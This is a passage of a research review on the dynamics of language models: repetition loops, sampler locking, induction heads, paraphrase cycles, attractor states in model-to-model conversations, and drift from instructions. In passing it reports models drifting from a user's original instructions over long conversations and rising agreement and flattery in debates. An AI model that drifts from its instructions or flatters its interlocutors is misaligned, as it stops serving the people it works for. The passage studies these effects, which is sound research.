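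This model does well on two of the tests for a behavioural model, economy and predicting an intervention, because it uses only three numbers to predict what a change of temperature will do. It does less well on held-out prediction, because those numbers come from a greedy run of the same loop, so someone must first let the language model enter the loop and record its logits. Farid lists as an open problem whether anyone could predict the start of a loop from the prompt and the weights before the language model generates any text.

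Larger models in the Pythia family, which were all trained on the same data, have larger gaps. The median final gap rose from 3.0 at 70 million parameters to 4.8 at a billion, and the temperature at which a loop has an even chance of surviving 16 cycles rose from 0.43 to 0.64. Larger models also wrote coherent text over a wider range of temperatures, so they are not worse overall. All these results come from a preprint whose loop experiments used models of up to a billion parameters. It is unknown whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

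Models can also get stuck without repeating the exact same text. Farid gave 18 school maths problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At a temperature of 0.2, the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 attempts reached the length limit, though none ended in an exact loop. The escape law doesn't cover this case because there is no fixed sequence of tokens whose logits we could read in advance.

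### When the sampler removes the exit

Most services sample from only part of the vocabulary. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9. Once the token that continues the loop reaches a probability of 0.9 by itself, it is the only candidate left, so the chance of leaving the loop there is zero. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. They found that in each model, 71% to 100% of the passages they tested were locked throughout the last ten repetitions under top-p sampling at 0.9, compared with none under plain sampling.

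Lowering the temperature before applying the cut-off makes locking easier because it raises the probability of the most likely token. At a temperature of 0.7, an original probability of 0.823 is enough to lock a position. In practice, a model can also get stuck in a loop without a cut-off. When Qwen3-4B was sampled this way at a temperature of 0.6, 53 of 360 texts looped until the limit of 3,000 tokens, compared with 59 under the developers' recommended settings.

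So the escape law describes the language model and its sampler together. Chen and Wang used the same reasoning to find a fault in DRY, a popular add-on that lowers a token's logit when the token would extend a word-for-word repetition. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the repeated passage, but a match can't extend across a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, because these recur legitimately in tables and code. If the longest stretch without any of these is g tokens, the penalty can't exceed 0.8 × 1.75^(g−3) with the default settings. This limit is 4.3 for g = 6 and 13.1 for g = 8.

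After 200 repetitions, the typical log-odds in ten of the eleven models were high enough to overcome the first penalty and keep the text locked under top-p sampling, but in only two were they high enough to overcome the second. The theory therefore predicts that DRY will fail on loops made of short lines. To test this, Chen and Wang inserted a colon after every g tokens of ordinary sentences. With DRY on, 61% of the previously locked passages stayed locked at g = 6 and 0.2% at g = 8. In freely generated text, all 199 loops that persisted under DRY had stretches of seven tokens or fewer.

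This is stronger evidence than the fit to the escape law, because the prediction specified which loops would survive a particular change and could have been wrong.

### Removing loops and writing better text

Chen and Wang then added a second penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. In 1,800 texts with structured formats such as tables, it cut loops from 167 under DRY alone to 34, and loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to zero. But when a user asks for word-for-word repetition, the success rate falls from above 90% to about 10%, as it does with DRY alone.

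Farid's attempts to control loops were less successful. GPT-2 avoids both repetition and incoherence only in a narrow range of temperatures. Farid counted a text as coherent if it didn't loop, repeated few four-token sequences by the standard of human writing, and wasn't assigned too low a probability by a second language model. By this measure, 82% of GPT-2's texts were coherent at a temperature of 0.8, but fewer than 25% were at 0.6 or 0.9.

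The first controller raised the temperature whenever it detected a loop. At a base temperature of 0.3, this reduced the share of texts that ended in a loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. The second deleted the loop and resampled from its first token, which removed every exact loop but left 91% of the texts repetitive. The third adjusted the temperature after every token according to how repetitive and how surprising the recent text was. Between 21% and 83% of its texts were coherent, so at best it did about as well as a fixed temperature of 0.8.

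Farid's explanation is that the controllers change the noise while the repeated text, which causes the large gap, stays in the context. Even the controller that deletes the loop keeps the text that led to it. Chen and Wang's penalty, by contrast, grows with the number of repetitions in the context, so it can increase as the gap does. But they judged it by loops, completed items and reasoning accuracy, while Farid judged the controllers by coherence, so the results are not directly comparable.

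### Why repetition raises the logit

The escape law takes the gap as given, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out why each repetition makes the next more likely. The usual explanation starts with induction heads, which are a type of attention head, a component that lets a network copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) defines an induction head as one that, given a sequence such as A, B, …, A, finds the token that followed the earlier A and predicts B again.

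This takes two layers of attention. In the first, a head at the position of B attends to the previous token and stores the fact that it was A. In the second, the induction head at the later A attends to the position where that fact is stored and raises the logit of B. One layer would not be enough, because the position of B would not yet hold any information about the token before it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes experiments on small attention-only models in which removing induction heads made the models worse at using patterns in the context. It adds that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

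A simple calculation shows how copying could make the gap rise and then level off. Suppose a head gives every matching position 100 times the weight of any other, the loop is 20 tokens long, and 200 other tokens came before it. After n copies, there are n matching positions and 19n + 200 others, so the matching positions receive a share of

100n / (100n + 19n + 200)

This is 31% after one copy, 63% after five and never more than 84%. The numbers are invented and real networks have many heads, but the curve has the right shape. Farid's measurements inside GPT-2 are consistent with this. The final hidden states for the same token in successive cycles became more alike, with the typical difference falling from 51% of the vectors' average length in the first cycle to 1.3% in the twelfth. Since the network computes the logits from this hidden state, the logits must settle too.

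Induction heads are probably only part of the explanation. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises several findings from 2025. Hiraoka and Inui identified neurons in the middle layers that respond to repeated patterns, and others in the top layers that promote copying. Yao and colleagues found directions in the hidden states that encode repetition. According to Wang and colleagues, loops arise when induction heads outweigh the other heads in determining the logits. The survey also describes a separate mechanism that appears very early in training, in which attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. The model can then loop without any earlier repetition to copy.

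Even copying may be spread across nearly every attention head rather than confined to a few. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads one at a time, starting with those that copied least. The network's total capacity to copy fell almost linearly from the first removal.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, provide the most direct evidence that more than one mechanism produces loops. They gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences, and 82% of the continuations became repetitive under greedy decoding. They then built a second set of prompts that already contained each repeated phrase twice. Both prompts in a pair led to exactly the same looping text, but the loop tokens had high probabilities from the start after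 the natural prompts, while after the constructed prompts their probabilities started much lower and rose steeply.

Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how much each attention head in a model with 1.4 billion parameters favoured the loop token over the strongest alternative. One head strongly favoured the loop only after natural prompts, and another only after prompts that contained repetition. Two others were active in both cases, but peaked about two cycles later after natural prompts. Natural loops plausibly start in some way other than copying, and begin to trigger copying once the context contains two copies. The method measures what each head adds to the output, and doesn't establish what would happen without that head.

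Some researchers have moved on to interventions. The method in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) compares what each part of a network adds to the hidden states in repetitive and normal outputs. It then picks the layer and coordinates that differ most, and weakens them while the model writes. If this stops a loop, those coordinates helped sustain it, but they may not have started it.

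The escape law holds whichever mechanism produces the gap, so we can't use it to identify the mechanism or to predict what would happen to a loop if a developer disabled the network's induction heads.

### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

A program can also create a loop by sending each complete output back to the model. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion parameters. They tested all eight on 1,000 English sentences and four of them on 400 Chinese sentences. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the next input.

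Each paraphrase came to resemble the one from two rounds earlier, rather than drifting further and further from the original. In one run with GPT-4o-mini, "safeguard" became "protection" and then "safeguard" again, and "dominating" became "overpowering" and then "dominating" again.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues used an edit distance d, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. With Tᵢ as the text after round i and M as the number of rounds, their score is

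τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), with i running from 3 to M

A τ of 1 means that every text is identical to the one two rounds earlier. For English sentences, τ was 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B. We can also read τ as the accuracy of a very simple behavioural model, which predicts that each text will be the same as the one two rounds earlier. For GPT-4o-mini, the predicted text differs from the actual one by an average edit distance of 0.17, whereas a direct paraphrase typically differs from its source by 0.68.

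Wang and colleagues compared every round with every other and found that neighbouring rounds differed more than rounds two apart, which suggests a cycle. A high score alone doesn't prove there is one, because a model that returned its input unchanged would also score 1. They attribute the cycle to paraphrasing being reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and the instruction to reword B rules out B itself. The model's probabilities supported this, because as the rounds went on, predicting the previous text from the current one became almost as easy as the reverse.

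The cycle survived most attempts to break it:

- Raising the temperature made successive texts differ more, but the two-step pattern remained until the output became nonsense.
- Switching at random between four prompts, or alternating between four models, didn't remove it.
- A prompt that demanded more varied grammar lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67.
- Editing 5% of the text after each round lowered it from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits were synonyms, 0.66 when they were insertions or deletions, and 0.62 when they swapped words.

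The cycle's persistence across models suggests that they tend toward similar wordings. But some of the cycle's strength comes from the experiment's design. Always keeping the most probable of ten candidates pushes the process toward a few wordings, and choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. Wang and colleagues also report a strong cycle for translation into another language and back. This is less surprising, since the two languages have to alternate and a high score only requires the text to change little over the round trip.

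The best support for their explanation came from changing the prompt. When it included the previous text as well as the current one, and the new paraphrase had to differ from both, the texts settled into a three-step cycle. We would expect this if the model returns to the most recent wording it is allowed to use.

### Pushing a settled loop

An attractor should pull the system back after a small disturbance, so a good test is to disturb a loop by different amounts and see whether it returns. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) reports this test on GPT-4o-mini, mostly in loops of 30 steps. Append loops added each output to the end of a growing text, replace loops kept only the latest output, and dialogue loops turned the outputs into turns in a conversation.

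Kaplanski injected between 5 and 400 tokens of new text at a chosen step. An embedding model turned the last 4,000 characters of the running text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into groups. A run's end state was the group in which it finished. Two runs in the same group may have quite different wording, so these states are much coarser than the exact cycles of a repetition loop.

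In the append loops, two undisturbed runs with the same prompt finished in different groups about 35% of the time because sampling is random. When one of the runs was disturbed with about 40 tokens of text, this rose to 50%. With 400 tokens it reached about 67%, only 32 percentage points above the undisturbed rate. The increase came from text written to look like a natural continuation, while off-topic text had almost no effect.

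A run can finish in a different group even if the injection didn't move it there and keep it there. Kaplanski therefore also counted the runs that changed groups at the injection and were still outside their original group at the end. In the standard append loop, which kept only the last 12,000 characters, this happened in about 36% of runs at 400 tokens. Only about 16% were still in the group they had entered after the injection.

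One reason was that the injected text dropped out of the context 10 to 15 steps later. When Kaplanski kept the whole history, the share of runs that stayed outside the original group passed 50% with injections of about 400 tokens and reached 75% to 80% at 1,500. The share still in the group they had first moved to fell from about half at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000. Most of this drop disappeared when the runs continued for another 50 steps, so it may not mean that very large injections are less effective. About half of the drop arose because the group was recorded right after the injection, when the model had written little in response and the grouping mainly reflected the injected text.

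These results come mainly from one model, with a partial replication on GPT-4.1-nano, another OpenAI model. The exact percentages will depend on the embedding model, the number of groups and the length of the runs. The floor set by random sampling probably matters more widely, because if results aren't compared with it, ordinary randomness looks like the effect of an intervention.

### Why the update rule matters

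We can write one step of such a loop as two operations:

yₜ ~ G(xₜ)
xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, yₜ)

Here xₜ is the text the model receives, G is the model with its sampler, yₜ is the output, and U is the program's rule for building the next input. In an append loop, U joins yₜ to xₜ and may cut off the oldest part. In a replace loop, U discards xₜ and keeps yₜ. The same G can therefore produce different dynamics when U changes.

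In Kaplanski's replace loops, a property of U can easily be mistaken for a property of the model. Almost all of these loops appeared to switch after an injection of any size. But in the default procedure, the injected text replaced yₜ and became the entire next input. None of the old state was left to return to, so the loop would have switched with any language model. When Kaplanski instead let the model read the injected text for one step and kept only the model's output as the next input, the switching rate fell to between 12% and 32%. This change in procedure changed the rate by 60 to 80 percentage points in replace loops and by 14 to 34 in append loops.

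The update rule also explains differences between the other cycles. Ordinary text generation appends each token, so copies of a repeated phrase accumulate in the context and the gap can grow. In the basic paraphrasing experiment, each text replaces the last, so the model can return to an old wording because that wording is no longer in its input. Adding one earlier text to the input changed the period from two to three without any change to the model.

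A programmer wrote U, so a behavioural modeller doesn't have to infer it from data and only needs to approximate G. But a model fitted to the whole loop mixes the two, so its predictions may fail when someone changes what the program keeps. For instance, if a developer made a coding agent summarise old tool logs instead of keeping them in full, the agent could settle into different patterns of behaviour even with the same language model.

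## Can the course of a conversation be predicted?

A conversation between two language models is also a loop, since each message enters both contexts and affects the next reply. Researchers have mostly tried to predict features coarser than the exact wording, such as what kind of talk the models will settle into, how far a model will stray from its instructions, and whether a user can steer it to a given result.

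### Two copies of one model

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's behaviour and safety, which described free conversations between copies of Claude. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that over 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with a tiny vocabulary. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other did, so a small bias builds up over many turns.

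Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in seven models from six developers. They told two copies of a model that they were free to explore any topic, opened with "Hello!" and let them exchange 60 messages. They ran five of these dialogues with each model.

The state in this experiment is one of six phases: (1) ordinary, task-focused talk, (2) reflection on the interaction itself, (3) discussion of consciousness and reality, (4) mutual thanks, (5) poetic talk of unity and the infinite, and (6) exchanges of symbols or very compressed phrases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each finished transcript and assigned it a phase, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same for overlapping windows of 14 messages. Phases 5 and 6 counted as spiritual bliss. Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached them in the first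 half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases.

These results depend heavily on the judge. Both judging models were also subjects of the experiment, and the six phases describe only progress toward bliss, so none of them fits a dialogue that settles into another repetitive pattern. Late in one Grok dialogue, message after message began with the same phrase about a court docket and went on to the next hearing or appeal. That looks like an attractor, but the dialogue was scored as phase 1. A long exchange of farewells, on the other hand, can be mistaken for phase 6. Lopez-Sola and colleagues therefore accepted phase 6 only if the dialogue had first spent at least four consecutive windows in phase 4 or above.

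They also plotted each dialogue's rate of phase change against its phase. In the four bliss models, the rate approached zero around phases 5 and 6, as it should near an attractor. But a dialogue at the top of a six-point scale can't rise any further, so this is weak evidence of an attractor.

Conversations should also reach an attractor from many starting points, but all 35 dialogues began with the same instructions and greeting, so they could not test this. In three additional runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash received an arithmetic problem instead of the greeting. None of these dialogues reached bliss, whereas all five that began with "Hello!" did. So copies of this model tend to reach bliss when they chat freely, but a single practical question at the start was enough to prevent this.

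The language model's name already predicts how a dialogue will end fairly well. Of the 30 dialogues from models other than Haiku, 21 ended in bliss, and the four bliss models produced 20 of the 30. Someone who knew only which model was talking would probably have guessed nearly every ending. A dynamical model has to improve on that guess, for example by predicting from the first ten messages which of Grok's dialogues will end differently from the rest. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did not try this.

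Each of the six models also answered a questionnaire with the finished dialogue in its context, to test whether the dialogue affected what the model wrote next. The questions were about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and the average score rose on all four scales. Dialogues that ended in bliss raised all four scores and the others raised most of them, so knowing whether a dialogue ended in bliss improves the prediction of the scores only a little. Even that small improvement may be due to differences between models, because the two groups of dialogues came largely from different ones.

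### Where debates end

Ko and Geiping use an embedding as the state instead of phases. They had seven models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, debate 20 controversial topics such as school uniforms and the death penalty. Two speakers took opposite sides for 20 turns, and were either copies of one model or two different models. An eighth model, Claude 4.5 Opus, debated only itself, for 10 turns.

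Ko and Geiping used an embedding model to turn each message into a vector of 384 numbers. They then subtracted the average vector for the topic, so that the result would reflect how a model argues more than what the debate is about. They took the final message's vector as the debate's endpoint. They report that when a model debates itself, its debates start in a shared region and end in a region specific to that model, which they call an attractor-like basin.

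Their main evidence is a separation score. Let W be the spread of a model's endpoints, meaning their average squared distance from their centre, and let d² be the average squared distance between this model's endpoints and those of its nearest rival. The score is d²/W. It ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping interpret any score above 1 as separation. However, some algebra shows that

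d² = W + W′ + c²

where W′ is the rival's spread and c is the distance between the two centres. The score can therefore never fall below 1, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. For Nemotron and Gemini Flash, c² comes to about 0.12, while Nemotron's own spread is 0.37.

The silhouette score is more informative. It compares each endpoint's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, and ranges from −1 to 1. The score was 0.07 when Ko and Geiping grouped the endpoints by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic. Shuffling the labels almost never produced a score as high as 0.07. The endpoints therefore differ somewhat by model, but the regions overlap a great deal. The regions also appeared when the speakers had no assigned sides, and a few repeated runs ended in similar places.

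If these regions were attractors in the strict sense, debates on different topics should become more alike as they go on. The spread across topics did shrink between the first and last turn in three of the eight models, most of all in Gemini Flash, where it fell by 40%. In the other five it grew, by as much as 2.6 times in Claude 4.5 Opus. These results fit the idea that each model has a recognisable style better than the idea that an attractor erases differences between topics.

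### Debates between different models

When two different models debate, their endpoints usually lie closer together than when each debates itself. The gap shrank by 24% on average over 17 pairings, from 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok and Gemini Flash. To find out which model moved, Ko and Geiping compare three endpoints for the same topic. Let p be model A's endpoint in a debate with itself, q be B's endpoint in a debate with itself, and m be A's endpoint in a debate with B. The pull on A is

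α = (m − p)·(q − p) / ‖q − p‖²

An α of 0 means A has not moved toward B, and an α of 1 means it has moved the whole way along the line. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, at 0.67, though nano debated only one other model. In 13 of the 17 pairings, the difference between the two models' pulls persisted when the topics were resampled. Qwen 3.5 and Grok debated twice in different arrangements, and both times Grok moved more than Qwen, by 0.26 and 0.23.

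Some pull would appear even if the partner had no influence. Suppose one of A's debates with itself happens to end at a point p unusually far from where A's debates normally end. Almost any other debate by A will then seem to have moved from p toward the other endpoints, including q. A fair comparison would use a second debate of A with itself in place of m. Ko and Geiping made such a comparison for movement at right angles to the line, and found that most of it was ordinary variation between topics.

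That sideways movement also limits how well we can predict an endpoint from α. The average pull is about 0.5 and the average sideways distance is 0.82, both as fractions of the distance between p and q. If we guess that A will end where it ended in a debate with itself, our typical error is √(0.5² + 0.82²), or 0.96. Knowing the pull exactly would reduce the error only to 0.82.

Ko and Geiping repeated the analysis with a second embedding model and got broadly the same ranking of pairs, although Grok and Gemini Flash now moved apart by 13%. The averaging method affected the results more than the choice of embedding did. When they averaged the endpoints over topics before comparing models, the average shrinkage rose from 24% to 44%, and the model that appeared to dominate changed in 7 of the 17 pairings.

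An embedding can also fail to capture the speakers' opinions. After every turn, Ko and Geiping asked the speakers how strongly they agreed with statements on the topic. For Gemini and GPT speakers on opposite sides, both the vectors and the stated opinions moved closer together. Grok's vectors became similar while its stated opinions stayed far apart, so the vectors are no use for predicting whether Grok will concede.

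Ko and Geiping had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, score the messages for traits such as agreement and flattery in order to describe the endpoints in words. Across all conversations, average agreement rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, and its partners began to do so too.

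This behavioural model does best on two of the four tests, economy and intervention. It needs one endpoint per language model and topic and one number for the pull, and swapping the partner is an intervention with measurable effects. It does less well on held-out prediction, because Ko and Geiping calculated the pulls from the same debates the pulls describe and did not use them to predict new pairings. Neither they nor Lopez-Sola and colleagues looked for their states inside the networks, where other researchers have measured a related drift away from the assistant persona.

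### Drift from the original instructions

In a long conversation, a language model may gradually stop following the instructions a user gave at the start. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that these errors level off rather than keep accumulating.

They measure drift at turn t as Dₜ, the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the tested model and those of a reference model with the same conversation in its context. Dₜ is zero if the probabilities are identical. Their reference model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was also reminded of the original goal. It is only a stand-in for correct behaviour, so a model could diverge from it by giving an equally good answer in a different style.

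Dongre and colleagues propose the recurrence

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g(Dₜ) is the systematic change at the current level of divergence, ηₜ is random noise of limited size, and δₜ is the effect of a correction such as reminding the model of its goal. An equilibrium D* is a level where the expected change is zero.

The simplest version makes g a straight line, g(D) = a + bD. Without noise or reminders, the rule becomes

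Dₜ₊₁ = a + (1 + b)Dₜ

and the fixed point is D* = −a/b. Subtracting D* from both sides gives

Dₜ₊₁ − D* = (1 + b)(Dₜ − D*)

so each turn multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 + b. Let a = 2 and b = −0.4. The fixed point is 5, and a conversation that starts at 10 goes to 8, 6.8 and 6.08. A single reminder that lowers D from 5 to 3 has only a temporary effect, since D then climbs back through 3.8 and 4.28. A reminder at every turn that subtracts 0.4 moves the fixed point itself, to 4.

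If b is between −1 and 0, D moves steadily toward the fixed point. If b is between −2 and −1, D overshoots the fixed point each turn, but by less each time. If b is below −2, the overshoots grow and D moves away from the fixed point.

Dongre and colleagues also give a general bound on the distance from equilibrium:

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ|D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, ε is the largest possible noise and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. They use it to argue that reminders stronger than the noise lower the equilibrium. But in that case the last term is negative, and after enough turns the whole right-hand side is too, which is impossible because a distance can't be less than zero. The linear version makes the same point about reminders without this problem.

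### What the experiments measured

In the first experiment, models rewrote a passage for eight turns and were required throughout to use exactly three bullet points, an academic tone and 100 to 200 words. Meanwhile, the user asked for a more conversational style, then for personal anecdotes. The second experiment used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, with a language model playing the customer. Dongre and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B.

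In τ-bench, the divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band. Reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence from 5.8 to 5.4 for Llama 8B, from 6.8 to 6.4 for Qwen and from 6.9 to 6.1 for Llama 70B. OpenAI's o1, acting as judge, also rated the customers' messages as closer to their goals with reminders, giving average scores of 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5, up from 2.7 to 2.9. These results are fair evidence that reminders help, and they don't depend on the recurrence.

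To estimate the equilibria, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next. The table adds the multiplier 1 + b to their results.

| Model | Condition | b | 1 + b | Equilibrium D* | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No reminders | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reminders | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No reminders | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
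| Llama 3.1 70B | Reminders | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No reminders | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reminders | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 | 0.54 |

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative values of b as a restoring force, and the values of D* as equilibria that reminders lower. But reminders raised the estimate of D* for Llama 70B. For Llama 8B with reminders, the multiplier is −1.44, so the fitted rule moves conversations away from the fixed point. A conversation one unit above it would be 1.4 units below it on the next turn and 2.1 above it on the turn after that.

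The estimates probably also rest on very little data. Eight turns give only seven changes between turns, and the published rank correlations are all multiples of 1/28, as they would be with seven points. The values given for GPT-4.1's divergence from itself disagree. One is below 0.05, another is about 0.7, and the fitted equilibrium is 1.8.

### A restoring force or an average?

Almost any series that stays within limits will give a negative b. If a series' average and variance don't change over time, b is 1 less than the correlation between one turn's divergence and the next turn's. That correlation is below 1, so b is negative. Even a random walk, which has no restoring force, usually gives a negative estimate when the series is this short.

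It helps to work out what pure noise would give. Suppose that Dₜ = M + eₜ, where M is a constant and the errors eₜ are independent of one another. Then

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = M + eₜ₊₁ − Dₜ

If each turn's divergence had nothing to do with the one before, the slope would be exactly −1 and the fixed point would be the average M. R² would be one half, because the change contains two equally large errors and Dₜ accounts for one of them. The results for GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B without reminders are consistent with this, with slopes of −0.96 and −1.05 and an R² of 0.49 for both.

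The recurrence and the average give different predictions after an unusual turn. In the example with a fixed point of 5 and a multiplier of 0.6, if D has just jumped to 10, the recurrence predicts 8 for the next turn, while the average predicts 5 and assuming no change gives 10. Researchers could fit the recurrence to some conversations and compare these forecasts on others. In the long run, the recurrence's average squared error is lower than the simple average's by a fraction (1 + b)², which would be 36% in the example, 19% for Llama 8B without reminders and about 0.2% for Llama 70B. Single reminders would allow a second comparison, because the recurrence predicts how many turns each reminder's benefit lasts.

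The recurrence is simple, but we don't know how well it predicts held-out cases. It predicts that reminders will lower the divergence, as most people would have guessed, but Dongre and colleagues did not predict by how much. They compared next-token probabilities and did not look inside the networks for anything like a restoring force. The data are useful evidence against runaway drift within eight to ten turns. Showing that conversations return to an equilibrium would require longer series and a forecast more accurate than simply predicting the average.

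### A potential function for agents

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, often with tools, to work on a task. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each state f of an agent has a number V(f), called its potential, and that the agent is more likely to move from a higher-potential state to a lower-potential one than to make the reverse move.

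The idea comes from the physics of systems in equilibrium. Let P(g|f) be the probability of moving from state f to state g, and π(f) the share of time the system spends in f in the long run. The system satisfies detailed balance if, for every pair of states,

π(f) P(g|f) = π(g) P(f|g)

In other words, moves from f to g are as frequent overall as moves from g to f. We can then define a potential whose differences give the ratios between forward and backward moves:

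ln [P(g|f) / P(f|g)] = V(f) − V(g)

This is a strong condition when there are three or more states. A cycle ends at the same potential where it began, so the logarithms around it must add up to zero. Equivalently, the product of the probabilities around the cycle in one direction must equal the product in the other direction.

Take three states A, B and C:

| Move | Probability | Reverse move | Probability | Logarithm of the ratio |
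|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.20 | B to A | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| B to C | 0.30 | C to B | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| C to A | 0.05 | A to C | 0.30 | −1.79 |

The logarithms add up to zero, and both products are 0.003. If we set V(C) to 0, then V(B) is 1.10 and V(A) is 1.79, and the system spends two thirds of its time in C. If we swap the last pair, so that C leads to A with probability 0.30 and A to C with probability 0.05, the sum becomes 3.58. The system then tends to circulate from A to B to C and back to A, and no potential can describe it.

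Song and colleagues ran this check on a word game. The model receives a word whose letters, numbered from 1 to 26, add up to 100, such as WIZARDS, and has to produce another, such as BUZZY. Each of three models produced 20,000 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave only 5 different valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 13, and Gemini eventually alternated between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE. This alternation is consistent with detailed balance, as are the two-step paraphrase cycles, because a cycle of two states uses the same two moves in either direction.

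GPT-5 Nano gave 645 different valid words. Among them, Song and colleagues found 140 sets of three words where they had measured transitions in both directions between every pair. For each set, they added up the logarithms of the transition probabilities around the loop in one direction, then in the other. The two sums agreed within sampling error.

A simpler model would pass the same check if it ignored the word it received and drew its answer from a fixed list, with probability q(g) for each word g. For a move from f to g, the ratio of forward to backward probabilities would be q(g)/q(f). These ratios cancel around any cycle, and the potential is just −ln q. The model would also pass if it drew from the list but never repeated the word it had just received. To show that the potential captures a sense of direction, researchers would have to show that it predicts transitions better than a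 table of how often the model gives each word.

### Fitting the potential

The second task was more realistic. An agent that used several language models and prompts tried to find a mathematical formula that fitted some data, and each formula it proposed was a state. Song and colleagues recorded 50,228 transitions between 7,484 formulas. They chose the potential to minimise what they call the action, in which every observed move from f to g contributes exp(−(V(f) − V(g))/2). A move uphill is costly and a move downhill is cheap. For one pair of states with forward probability P and backward probability R, and with x as the drop in potential, the cost is

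P exp(−x/2) + R exp(x/2)

This is lowest when x = ln(P/R), which is what detailed balance requires.

The fitted differences in potential had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithms of the measured ratios. But each formula had its own potential, so the fit had thousands of free parameters, and the correlation was calculated on the same transitions used to fit them. If the measured pairs formed no closed cycles, a potential would fit them perfectly however the agent behaved. The three-state check is therefore better evidence, and Song and colleagues report that the formulas passed it.

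They then searched for an equation to calculate the potential from a formula's features, such as its complexity and whether its syntax is valid. The best one had 49 parameters. Of the 9,769 moves with a probability above 0.05, 70% lowered this potential, 26% raised it and 5% left it unchanged. The agent also preferred some low-potential formulas that fitted the data no better than others, so the potential represents which formulas the agent tends to write rather than how well they fit.

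An equation with 49 parameters is much simpler than thousands of separate potentials, and Song and colleagues could test it on formulas that the agent had never proposed. But we can't predict what the agent will do next from the potential alone. Forward and reverse transition probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 give the same difference in potential as 0.02 and 0.01, so a full transition rule must also include how often the agent moves between each pair of states. Song and colleagues suggest that controlling the potential might stop a model from getting stuck, which would be a good test by intervention. They propose detailed balance as a conjecture about language models in general, independent of architecture and prompts, so they make no claim about where in a network the potential might be.

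The word game is also a replace loop, so the latest word is the state by construction. In a conversation with a chatbot, the last message alone may not be enough to predict what comes next.

### Which results can a user reach?

Users usually care more about where they can steer a conversation than where it drifts by itself. Control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, has precise terms for this. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava and colleagues, 2023) applied them to language models, treating the prompt as the control input. According to Dongre and colleagues' summary, it showed that short prompts can dramatically change which outputs a model can reach.

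Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, extend the approach to dialogues and need no access to the network. Let x₀ be the opening of a conversation, uₜ the user's message at turn t, and yₜ a measured attribute of the reply, such as its length. The reachable set contains every value that some sequence of messages can produce after t turns:

R(x₀, t) = { y : some u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ give yₜ = y }

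A model is controllable on a set of values Y′ if there is a t for which a user can reach every value in Y′ from every opening x₀. For example, if a user can get sentences of 2 to 8 words after one greeting and 4 to 10 after another, the model is controllable on lengths of 4 to 8, at least for these two greetings.

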